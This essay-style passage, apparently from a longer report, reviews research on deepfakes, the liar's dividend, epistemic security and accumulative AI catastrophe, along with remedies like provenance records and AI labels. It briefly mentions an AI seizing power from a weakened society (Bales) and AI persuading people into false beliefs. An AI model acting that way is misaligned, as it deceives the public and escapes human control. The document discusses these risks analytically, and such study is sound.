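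The generators of 2025 and 2026 have made video easier to fake. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven recent generators to make videos of a single person speaking, as if in an interview or at a podium. Participants caught 52.6% of these fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other collections of more conventional deepfakes, such as swapped or reanimated faces.

How an AI video is made also affects how easily people spot it. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), people recognised 79% of the AI videos that started from a still image but only 43% of those made from a written description. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people caught 72% of deepfake videos.

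| Material | Source | Fakes recognised | Genuine items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice clones | Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 67% |
| Voice clones | Lavan and colleagues | 42% | 62% |
| Silent five-second videos of speakers | Shykula and colleagues | 53% | 76% |
| Videos made from a written description | Sarfraz and colleagues | 43% | 64% |
| Deepfake videos | *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 72% | 79% |

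Hearing a speaker whose voice is familiar, such as a president, can help people spot a deepfake. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested people on political speeches, and Barrington and colleagues describe the accuracy in that research as consistently 80% or more. But Groh and colleagues also found that the newest synthetic speech was harder to detect than a voice actor's impression.

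Detection software does not solve the problem yet. Shykula and colleagues tested nine automatic detectors trained on older fakes. The detector that did best on an earlier collection ranked a fake as more suspicious than a genuine video 94% of the time. On the new videos, its rate fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and the highest rate among the nine was 70%.

People can predict fairly accurately how well they will tell AI-made videos from real ones, but they think others will do worse. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 Americans watched videos of everyday scenes such as cats playing, half of them made with AI. They expected to judge 62% correctly, and they did. However, the average participant also expected to do better than about 63 out of 100 Americans. Participants who were too sure of individual answers were more inclined to call videos genuine and more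 willing to share them.

### Do deepfakes mislead more than written lies?

Deepfake videos matter most if they can persuade people of things that written lies could not. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested this with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. They used a professional actor to fake a scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, and showed it in a mock Facebook feed as a video, an audio clip or text. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video did not make people feel significantly worse about Warren than an ordinary attack advert did.

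In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), however, 54 experts rated video deepfakes a greater threat than AI-made text (6.19 versus 5.57 out of 7), although they ranked text highest for health misinformation. The experts may be thinking of better videos than Barari and colleagues could make in 2020. But *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) also suggests that deepfakes may be no more persuasive than false text.

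One reason is that people judge a video partly by whether its content is plausible. In a second experiment by Barari and colleagues, 89% of participants recognised a deepfake in which Donald Trump announced his resignation, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made a dull point about a tax plan. Forgers therefore face a trade-off, because the most damaging claims often make people suspicious. Some damaging claims are still plausible, however, such as a mayor taking a bribe.

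Readers can rarely tell whether a person or an AI wrote an article, but this only matters if the article is false, and people write plenty of false articles too. The main advantage of AI is that it lets one person produce hundreds of competent articles in a day, though these still have to find readers to mislead more people.

Telling people that a video is fake does not completely undo its effect. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a video of a fictional local official, secretly filmed in a bar, who seemed to admit to taking a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 among those who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who first read that this particular video was a deepfake. It was −0.29 among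 people who saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Many people who believed the warning still relied on the video. Because the official was invented, they may have thought they were supposed to, so the effect could be weaker with a real politician.

### When the guilty call the evidence fake

The liar's dividend exists, but it is more reliable against written stories than video. For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

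After written stories, both versions of the claim that the story was fake raised support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed the politician when there was no reply, and 32 to 34% did when the politician called the story fake. The tactic worked on independents and, to a lesser extent, on supporters of the other party.

It mostly failed against video, with three of the four tests finding no clear benefit. In the fourth, from November 2022, the statement blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that party loyalty may have been stronger just after that month's elections, or that more people had heard of deepfakes by then. The share of participants who had never heard of them was 22% in the earlier video experiment and 8% in late 2022.

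Calling a story fake won more support than apologizing, but only slightly more than simply saying "I didn't do it," and that difference could be due to chance. Politicians were denying true stories long before AI, so deepfakes may have added little to what a liar could already gain. But Schiff and colleagues raise the possibility that people now find even plain denials more believable because they know fakes exist.

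The false claims may not have worked by making people doubt the story. Some people may just like a politician who fights back. In four of the experiments, the researchers found no consistent drop in belief. When they later asked more clearly whether the politician "really said" the remark, belief fell from 44% to about 35%.

The results for video are reassuring but old. In 2022, few people had seen an AI turn a written description into a convincing video of someone speaking, so the excuse "that video is a deepfake" was harder to believe than it is now. Schiff and colleagues mention that such a claim, about a video of Gabon's president looking healthy, has already helped set off an unsuccessful military coup there.

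A reminder that deepfakes exist can make people doubt a genuine confession, even if nobody has called it fake. Clark and Lewandowsky also filmed a real version of the bribery video. Viewers who got no warning rated the official's guilt at 2.18, while those who had first read a general warning that deepfakes exist rated it at 1.49. The same warning lowered the rating for the fake version much more, from 2.14 to 0.73. Each group had only about 40 people. The researchers falsely told another group that the genuine video was a deepfake, and many believed them. When they tried this with a different video, in which a vegan influencer admitted being seen eating meat, it made no clear difference.

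People also doubt evidence selectively. Barari and colleagues showed participants genuine footage of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with the Russian president after an election. Half of Republicans accepted it as authentic, but only 20% of Democrats did. When the clip was genuine footage of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats accepted it. If two groups do this often enough, they will disagree about basic facts while each remains quite confident. This can happen without deepfakes and is a serious problem for a democracy, but it differs from giving up on facts.

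### Why suspecting everything is a mistake

When fakes are uncommon, people who treat every video with suspicion will reject mostly real ones. Suppose a viewer sees 10,000 videos, of which 1 in 100 is fake, and judges 80% of both kinds correctly. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* found that people were about this accurate. The viewer will catch 80 of the 100 fakes but also reject 1,980 of the 9,900 real videos, so only about 4% of the rejected videos will be fake.

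The suspicious viewer would make 2,000 mistakes, compared with 100 for a viewer who believed every video. The results are worse at the accuracy Shykula and colleagues measured, with about 2% of the videos called fake actually being fake.

Most experiments hide this problem because about half of their items are fake. At that proportion, 80% of the videos the same viewer rejected would be fake. If only one video in five were fake, half of the rejected videos would be. Nobody knows the true proportion online, and it differs from place to place. An anonymous clip that appears the night before an election deserves more suspicion than a recording of a council meeting on the council's own website.

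Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, someone circulated a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. It was too crude to fool many people, but believing a more convincing one could have done far more damage than doubting a thousand genuine videos about trivial things. So it makes sense to check the rare video that would change an important decision, and to do it by tracing the video's source rather than looking for visual flaws.

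### Do people give up?

The idea that deepfakes confuse people rather than deceive them goes back to an early British experiment. The researchers used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which the comedian Jordan Peele makes Obama appear to insult Trump, then reveals the trick. They showed 2,005 people either the full video or one of two shorter versions without the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult. People who saw the shorter versions were no more likely to say yes, but they were more likely to say they didn't know. Those who didn't know also trusted news on social media less.

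This is a fairly small step towards information collapse. "I don't know" is a sensible answer to a question about everything Obama has ever said, and some distrust of news on social media may be healthy. Everyone in the experiment saw a video, so it can't show how much a deepfake lowered trust compared with seeing no video.

Later evidence is mixed. Schiff and colleagues expected trust in the media to fall when a politician falsely dismissed a true story as misinformation, but it was no lower than when the politician stayed silent. However, trust was already low, at 23 to 33%, and people saw only one or two such claims. Clark and Lewandowsky cite other experiments in which general warnings about deepfakes made people distrust all videos, including real ones, or online news in general.

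Convincing AI voices can make listeners doubt real ones. Lavan and colleagues played the same 40 human voices to two groups of listeners. The group that heard them mixed with fairly unconvincing AI voices called the human voices human 81% of the time. For the group that heard them mixed with good clones, the figure was 62%. This is probably the clearest small-scale example of how fakes could damage trust in genuine evidence.

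But people who know they are looking at a mix of real and fake material have not concluded that everything is fake. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study showed almost no overall bias towards answering "AI" or "human". In Shykula and colleagues' test, people still accepted three-quarters of the genuine videos as real. Groh and colleagues found that varying the share of fakes had no significant effect on how well people told real speeches from fake ones.

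All of these experiments are short, and people would give up slowly. A better test would follow people for months while some saw many more fakes than others, then measure whether they still checked important claims. Surveys can't replace such a test. Many Americans told AP-NORC that they had tuned out political news, but their reasons may have been unrelated to fakes.

### How much do we depend on recordings?

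Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge a society would lose if recordings stopped being convincing. Regina Rini argues that video and audio act as an "epistemic backstop" for what people tell each other. If two people disagree about what a politician said, a recording can settle it. People are also more careful to tell the truth when they know a recording might contradict them. On this view, deepfakes could make what people say less reliable too, because liars would have less to fear.

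The death of George Floyd in 2020 illustrates Rini's point. Minneapolis police first announced that Floyd had died after a "medical incident". A teenager's phone video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck. Without the video, a few bystanders would have had only their word to contradict the police.

Don Fallis makes a related argument about how much information a video carries. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a mayor takes bribes. If the mayor is guilty, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will appear, and if the mayor is innocent, there is a 1% chance that a convincing fake will appear. When a video appears, the chance of guilt rises to about 85%. Now suppose AI makes fakes so easy to produce that an innocent mayor has a 20% chance of being targeted by one. The same video then raises the chance of guilt only to about 22%, so it is much weaker evidence, even if it is genuine.

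Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disagrees with both, arguing that deepfakes do not necessarily taint every video and that recordings are not the only way to check what people say. The example supports part of this reply. If a broadcaster with a good record films the mayor and the chance of a fake from that source stays at 1%, the video is as informative as ever. People therefore lose much less if they can still tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

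Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that talk of an "epistemic apocalypse" also misreads history. People have faked photographs and films since the nineteenth century. Some were good evidence because of social practices, such as the rules that newspapers and courts developed for handling them, and not simply because a machine had made them. In 1917, for example, two girls in Yorkshire photographed themselves with paper fairies, and the pictures later convinced the writer Arthur Conan Doyle that they were genuine.

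Courts managed for centuries with witnesses and documents, which is good evidence that people can know things without trustworthy recordings. Even in Floyd's case, the jury heard from the teenager and other bystanders and saw police body camera footage, in addition to the phone video. But someone with one recording, no other witnesses and a powerful opponent would lose more than a newspaper or a government if people stopped trusting recordings, because fewer people would take that person's word for where the recording came from.

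### The sceptics and the 2026 midterms

Several researchers thought the early alarm about AI misinformation was exaggerated. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that more false content would not make people consume much more of it, because most people pay little attention to unreliable sources and those who want false stories can already find plenty. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes and concluded that AI was not the main problem. "Cheap fakes", which use simple editing or a false caption, were much more common.

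A simple fake can be deadly. In April 2018, a video spread on WhatsApp in India that seemed to show two men on a motorbike snatching a child. It came from a Pakistani film about child safety, and someone had cut the ending, in which one of the men holds up a sign telling parents to be careful. Mobs killed at least nine innocent people over the following eight weeks. Making the video required no AI, so even a perfect deepfake detector would have passed it as genuine footage.

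The argument about demand still holds up well, but the comparison with cheap fakes has weakened. Someone who wants a video of a rival doing something shameful can now generate one instead of looking for old footage that fits. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project counted more than 220 adverts with AI-generated material in the 2026 US midterm campaign, most of which did not disclose it. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes adverts with defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), experts worry that voters will believe such fakes and also start to doubt what is real.

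These reports came out before the vote and show how common the adverts were, but no published study yet seems to have measured their effect on voters. Some of the 220 were probably so crude that few people took them for real footage. Viewers also expect a campaign to exaggerate, and in 2020 even a realistic deepfake did about as much damage as a normal attack advert. The midterms therefore show that the sceptics were wrong if they expected AI fakes to stay rare in politics, but not that they were wrong about how persuasive the fakes would be.

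Another operation from the same autumn is more worrying. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. OpenAI detected and stopped the effort, but some legitimate outlets had already published the reporters' work. People already distrust the source of an attack advert, but these stories had the credibility of real newspapers, so a careful reader who ignored anonymous videos and relied on the local paper could have believed them.

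Asking an AI to check pictures or recordings would not have helped much either. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots on false claims about elections. The chatbots consistently argued against conspiracy theories, but most of them could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

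## Could the loss of shared truth ruin a civilisation?

Losing shared truth probably would not ruin a civilisation by itself, but it could leave a society less able to survive wars, pandemics and other disasters. Most specialists who call it a severe risk have this indirect effect in mind. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be. AI might also reduce the danger by helping people find out what is true.

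When a river is about to flood, someone has to read the gauge, and the people downstream have to receive the warning and believe it in time to leave. A fake video that makes them wait an hour for confirmation may cause some of them to drown, even if it doesn't convince them that the river is low.

### Epistemic security

Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, use the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to reliably protect the ways it produces, distributes, acquires and judges information. They held workshops on six invented crises, which are listed in *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. One was "epistemic babble", in which most people can no longer tell truth from fiction, much as in information collapse. The others were a pandemic, an economic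 collapse, a state fake news campaign, a character assassination and an ethnic cleansing.

Besides deliberate lies, Seger and colleagues worry about "blunderers", who spread false information by mistake, and about the amount of information, since someone who gets 300 messages a day may miss the one about the flood. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* points out that in one respect the world is more epistemically secure than ever, because people can make vaccines and might be able to deflect an asteroid. But they still have to recognise good information. CSER adds that a community is less likely to act together if its members disagree about what the crisis is or whether a proposed response would work.

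A newer exercise shows how bad information could start a crisis as well as slow the response to one. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes a bank run that experts imagined at workshops in September 2025. Hostile states spread exaggerated but plausible stories about British banks. Thieves then steal small sums from real accounts, and the stories present the thefts as evidence of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic, and so many customers move their money at once that the banks' systems fail. When one bank needs emergency help from the Treasury, people take this as proof that the stories were true.

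Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. The rumours were easier to believe because the bank's share price had fallen. But Metro Bank survived, and governments have rescued many banks in worse trouble. A national bank run could meet the tests of reach and loss, but it would probably fail the test of permanence. The workshop also doesn't show how likely the story is, because the experts chose the events to see where they would lead.

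### A blackout in 2035

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that harms like these could become existential by weakening a society until it can't recover from a shock. Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a large total. The standard example of the opposite, "decisive" kind of catastrophe is a superintelligence that is told to make paper clips and takes over the world's resources to do it.

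The paper illustrates the idea with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. It is set in 2035:

1. People can hardly tell deepfakes from real footage, and personalised propaganda sways elections and stirs up unrest.
2. Criminals break into household devices such as smart fridges, at first to steal identities. Later, networks of hacked devices attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs.
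3. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens in the name of national security. People begin to censor themselves, and they lose trust in the media and in public institutions.
4. AI helps firms create investments that look safer than they are, and automated trading makes market swings faster and larger.
5. Surveillance systems single people out unfairly, and fewer people dare to object.
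6. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out.
7. Propaganda has left people too divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks fail, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In this story, manipulation first divides people and then, after the blackout, makes it harder for them to cooperate. Surveillance does its damage before the blackout, by making people quieter and less trusting rather than by keeping a dictator in power, as in the usual surveillance scenario. People are therefore in a worse position when the blackout comes.

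The cyberattack causes so much of the scenario's damage that it is hard to tell what the loss of shared truth adds. Losing power on three continents would be a disaster even for people who trusted their governments completely. Showing that shared truth matters would require comparing two societies that suffer the same blackout, one trusting and one not, and explaining why only the second never recovers. Kasirzadeh argues that recovery would be extremely hard and that the collapse might be irreversible, but does not show that it would be.

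### Several crises at once

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion with less storytelling. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In Bales's version, AI causes several different harms, which interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the result is an existential catastrophe.

The interaction is the most interesting part. Bales suggests four ways in which AI could weaken a society's general ability to deal with problems:

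- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and patience, as COVID did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves, for example by using private hospitals when public ones shut down, and so have little reason to fix anything.
- Disinformation and rapid change could make it hard for people to agree on what the problems are.

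Loss of shared truth is one of four weaknesses, and each could make the others worse. A worker who loses a job to AI may become more willing to believe false stories about who is to blame, and a government that people distrust will find it harder to help that worker.

From there, Bales sees three routes to an existential catastrophe. A few people could gain extreme power while everyone else is too disorganised to stop them. Competing groups could hand so many decisions to AI that nobody steers society any more. Or an AI could seize power from a society too weak to resist, even if the same attempt would fail today. Bales acknowledges that all three are speculative. He also deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and leaves out cases in which AI helps, so the paper can show that a polycrisis is worth investigating but not that it is likely.

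### The risk multiplier

In a footnote, Bales mentions another possibility, that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics or nuclear war. It deserves more than a footnote, because it is the best reason to treat the loss of shared truth as a severe risk. The argument runs like this:

1. Societies survive many threats by noticing them, agreeing on what is happening and correcting their mistakes.
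2. AI could make societies worse at this.
3. If it does, other catastrophes become more likely.
4. Even a small increase in the yearly risk adds up if it lasts for generations.

The response to ozone depletion is a good example of a society correcting a mistake. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that caused it, even though manufacturers had spent years disputing the science. If nobody had trusted the measurements, people would have gone on making the chemicals.

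Suppose, for illustration, that a threat that could end civilisation appears once every 50 years on average, and society fails to stop it 5% of the time. The risk of ruin is then 0.1% a year. If confusion about basic facts raises the failure rate to 10%, the yearly risk doubles to 0.2%, even though society still stops nine threats out of ten. Over a century, the total risk rises from about 9.5% to 18%. In this example, a loss of shared truth that killed no one directly would add as much yearly risk as all the existing threats already posed together.

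The doubling is an assumption, and not every threat depends on what people believe. If only half of the original risk depended on beliefs, and that half doubled, the total risk over a century would be about 14%.

### Is AI making people worse at correcting mistakes?

The evidence that deepfakes make people give up on the truth is weak, but there are other ways AI could make societies worse at correcting mistakes. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026) describes three. AI can persuade and manipulate people. It can encourage "cognitive offloading", in which people leave their thinking to AI and may get worse at it. And people and AI systems can learn from each other's output until both draw on a narrower range of ideas. Seger and Kasirzadeh are among the paper's 30 authors, so it is not independent support for their earlier work.

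Offloading may be the most serious of the three, because it can happen without anyone lying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", or accepting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. People who used AI did better than people without it when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was faulty. Consulting the AI made them more confident even when it led them to the wrong answer. This is almost the opposite of information collapse, because these people trust a source too much. If everyone in a country consulted the same AI, they could agree about everything and still miss a serious mistake.

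AI could also stop institutions from hearing about problems. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) warns that AI changes how much effort it takes to participate in public life and can make institutions respond less accurately to the public. For example, a council that used to get 50 letters a year about a dangerous bridge might overlook them among 40,000 AI-written letters on other subjects.

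Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what might happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. Forethought, a research organisation, lists four dangers under the heading "epistemic disruption":

- AI becomes extremely good at arguing for false claims.
- People learn to distrust clever arguments and become stubborn, so they ignore good arguments too.
- AI helps harmful ideologies spread by finding the versions that people are most likely to pass on.
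- AI discovers something important and true, and society fails to take it seriously.

Of these, a stubborn refusal to believe any AI is the closest to information collapse, and it could do harm even if AI persuasion never worked. People who refused would also ignore an AI that had correctly detected a new disease.

None of this shows that catastrophes have become more likely. Getting more questions wrong in an experiment is very different from mishandling a nuclear crisis, and a government has advisers, rivals and journalists to point out its mistakes.

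### Societies that survived false beliefs

History gives good reason to doubt the argument. In the fourteenth century, nobody in Europe knew what caused the Black Death. It killed at least a third of the population, but European civilisation recovered. Forethought notes that early modern Europeans executed tens of thousands of people as witches. They also fought long wars over religion, yet they still brought in the harvest. A society can apparently survive without agreeing on much, as long as people know enough about practical things like crops and floods.

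Kasirzadeh replies that past collapses are a poor guide because the modern world is much more connected. COVID, for instance, began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is true, but connections also help people recover. Scientists in different countries shared what they knew about the virus, companies shipped vaccines around the world, and civilisation did not collapse.

A better reply is that medieval people lacked the means to destroy civilisation. A king with absurd beliefs could ruin a country, but he couldn't start a nuclear war or release an engineered virus. Forethought adds that absurd beliefs used to harm the people who held them. A farmer who was wrong about frost, for example, went hungry. If machines do most of the work, people may be able to hold false beliefs for years with little harm to themselves. They might then discover their mistakes only in a rare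 emergency, when it was too late to learn from them.

A society may also need fewer well-informed people than the argument assumes. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. The public knew nothing about it, so their beliefs did not affect the outcome. Protecting the judgement of a few hundred people in such positions might do more for survival than raising trust in the news. But Petrov had to disbelieve a machine, and Shaw and Nave's results suggest this may become harder when the machine is an AI that is usually right.

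### Damage that people can repair

The damage may also be temporary. If the yearly risk doubles for only ten years and then returns to 0.1%, the total risk over a century is about 10.4%, hardly more than the original 9.5%. People have adapted before, as when courts and newspapers developed rules for handling photographs. A generation that grows up with AI fakes may learn which sources to trust.

People who worry about accumulating harm reply that false beliefs can last a very long time. Forethought points out that the false story that Jews murdered Christians for their blood persisted for centuries. Some beliefs also come with ways to explain away the evidence against them. They also point to a possible loop, described by Bales, in which disinformation damages the economy, unemployment alienates people, and alienated people believe more disinformation.

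The second reply is about timing, and I find it more convincing.

The ten bad years might come when other dangers are already high. If new weapons or uncontrolled AI raised the normal risk to 1% a year for a decade, and confusion doubled it to 2%, the risk over those ten years would rise from about 9.6% to 18%. That is as much extra risk as a century of confusion would add in quieter times. Forethought thinks this order of events is quite possible, because AI may be able to disrupt a society's reasoning before anyone can use AI to manage the disruption.

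### Where is the threshold?

Nobody knows how much damage a society can take before it collapses for good. Kasirzadeh writes of a "critical threshold" but leaves its value to other research, and says it is still an open question which early warning signs would show that a society was approaching it. This makes the accumulative account hard to test. If trust fell for twenty years and nothing collapsed, its defenders could say the threshold was further away.

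Kasirzadeh answers that a realistic account has to be complicated because real societies are, and that computer simulations could refine it. But unless researchers can check a simulation against real events, the threshold it produces will largely reflect the numbers they put in. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason to think accumulative catastrophes are less likely than decisive ones. That may be right, but both could still be unlikely.

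The risk-multiplier argument is easier to test because it needs no threshold. If it is right, each loss in a society's ability to correct mistakes adds some risk, and researchers could look for those losses in ordinary emergencies. They could measure how long people take to leave after an evacuation order, or how much money customers withdraw after a false rumour about a bank. If people still left as quickly in places where trust in the news had fallen sharply, the argument would look much weaker.

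### AI as a forecaster

AI could also make societies better at noticing threats, and Forethought expects AI to improve reasoning overall. Forecasting is the clearest example so far. Forethought suggested that AI could become better at predicting events than the best human forecasters, and in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest.

In the invented example, an AI that helped society halve its failure rate from 5% to 2.5% would cut the risk over a century from 9.5% to about 4.9%. It might do this by telling a health minister in January that a new virus had a 30% chance of causing a pandemic, while there was still time to order tests and masks. But the minister would have to believe the forecast, and so would the people the minister asked to stay at home.

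Forethought suggests that AI systems could earn trust by answering checkable questions well, and that this trust might extend to harder ones. It also points to Community Notes on X, which adds context to misleading posts and uses votes to decide which notes to show. For common events, people can test an AI's forecasts against what happens. If it gives each of 100 events a 20% chance, about 20 should happen. But this test is little help with the rarest disasters, since people would have to wait thousands of years to find out whether a yearly risk was 0.1% or 0.2%.

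Many people would also ask who owned the forecaster. Few Americans trust AI companies, and a forecast that helped its owner would look suspicious even if it was right. Forethought's assumption that competition will favour honest AI, because users prefer it, is doubtful. In the conspiracy experiments, people rated the AI more highly when it had argued them into a false belief. Leaders may not prefer honest AI either, and Forethought concedes that they might follow only the advice they already like.

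Others may trust AI too much. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that language models often replace ordinary search and give people personal and specialist advice, so their reliability matters a great deal. If an AI had won every forecasting contest for ten years, its errors would be especially dangerous because hardly anyone would check its forecasts.

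Rivals could deal with both problems by running separate forecasters and publishing the predictions in advance. If the government's system and the opposition's both predicted a 90% chance of a flood, people on either side would have a reason to leave without trusting the other side. This would work less well if both parties had bought the same model.

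## Do the scenarios feed one another, and do their remedies conflict?

The three scenarios can reinforce one another, and a remedy for one can make another worse. The clearest conflict is over identity checks. Checking that everyone online is a real person would keep out fake crowds, but if the checks record names, a government can use them to find its critics. Newer designs for these checks avoid much of this conflict, though they still depend on institutions that a determined government could take over.

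### Can control and confusion belong to one story?

A surveillance state and information collapse can coexist if they affect different people, even though the first seems to need order and the second is a kind of disorder. A ruler can have accurate information about everyone while the public can't tell what is true or what their neighbours think.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, argues in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that the best subjects for a totalitarian regime are people who can no longer tell fact from fiction, rather than convinced Nazis or Communists. In a passage reproduced in Hicks's *Hannah Arendt on manipulating mass psychology*, she describes people who would "believe everything and nothing" at the same time. If someone proved that their leaders had lied, they would say they had known all along and admire the leaders' cleverness.

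Arendt's claim is plausible, because a convinced Communist can accuse the leader of betraying communism, while someone who thinks everybody lies has little reason to object to one more lie. But she was interpreting Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union, and did not measure what their people believed. A regime made up entirely of cynics might also struggle to find anyone willing to fight for it.

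China provides more direct evidence. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes three ways the Chinese government limits what people learn. It frightens them with punishment, it makes information slow or awkward to reach, and it publishes so much other material that they miss what it wants to hide. Roberts calls the last method flooding.

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) estimates that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year, or roughly one for every three people in China. The researchers learned what these posts looked like from more than 43,000 of them in leaked emails from a local propaganda office. The posts mostly avoided arguing with critics, and instead changed the subject and praised the country and the Communist Party's history. Many people had believed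 that the government paid as many as two million people to pose as ordinary citizens and argue its case online. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Behind China's viral curtain*, the posts were meant to look like sudden waves of popular interest and to distract from anything that might lead people to act together.

Suppose residents of a town plan to march against a chemical plant. People may notice if a censor deletes every post about the march, and conclude that the government is worried. But if 500 cheerful posts about a national holiday push those posts down the page, someone who would have joined may never see them.

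This is distraction, which is milder than the confusion Arendt described. It shows that a regime can gain by overloading people, but not that it would want them to doubt everything, because it would then have trouble getting them to leave before a flood, for example.

People, mostly government employees, wrote the posts in the leaked emails. AI could write a year's supply, 448 million posts, for about $18,000. That assumes 100 tokens per post, or about 45 billion tokens in total, at Google's 2025 price of 40 cents per million tokens of text written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Running convincing accounts and getting people to read the posts would cost more.

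Confusion could also create demand for surveillance. After a wave of fraud with cloned voices, voters might welcome a law that ties every online account to a passport. But fakes could also hinder a police state, if dissidents sent the secret police so many false recordings that real ones were hard to find. Even so, the police could still trust their own cameras, and they wouldn't have to convince a jury.

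### Proving what is real

One remedy for information collapse is a provenance record, which shows where a picture or recording came from. The best-known standard, C2PA, attaches signed details to a file, such as its author, its editing history and the tool that made it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, point out that screenshots and some websites remove the record. A missing record therefore proves very little. Provenance is more useful to people who want to show that something is genuine, such as a broadcaster with original footage.

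The record could endanger someone who has filmed police violence. A name, time and place would help convince a court, but they would also help the officers find the witness. The standard allows people to leave their names out. But if newspapers and websites came to distrust anonymous recordings, the witness would have to choose between staying safe and being believed.

Labels on AI content have a different problem, which is that people read too much into them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union social media posts that paired a claim with a picture. Only some participants saw "AI-Generated" labels on pictures. When a false claim came with an AI-made picture, people recognised the claim as false 84.9% of the time if the picture was labelled and 82.1% if it wasn't.

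Despite that small gain, participants who saw labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. The labels made them more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures and less likely to believe true claims with AI-made ones. They seem to have taken the label as a sign of whether the claim was true, when it only describes how the picture was made.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar "implied truth effect" for warnings. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after being told how the warnings work. The edited film clip that led to killings in India would have had no AI label, so labels on other items might have made it even more believable.

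Labels can also put people who are honest about using AI at a disadvantage. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that in 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or required. A propagandist who leaves off the label avoids this loss of trust, and the unlabelled post may look more credible beside labelled ones.

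Labelling also gives power to whoever assigns the labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which malicious misinformation labels made authentic content less credible. A government in charge of labelling could exploit the liar's dividend by labelling a genuine video of police violence as misinformation.

### Warnings that make people doubt the truth

General warnings about misinformation can have the same side effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention experiments with just over 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong that tested three common remedies: fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation, and news coverage of the problem. Most versions of the remedies lowered belief in false claims, but in the United States and Poland most also lowered belief in true ones.

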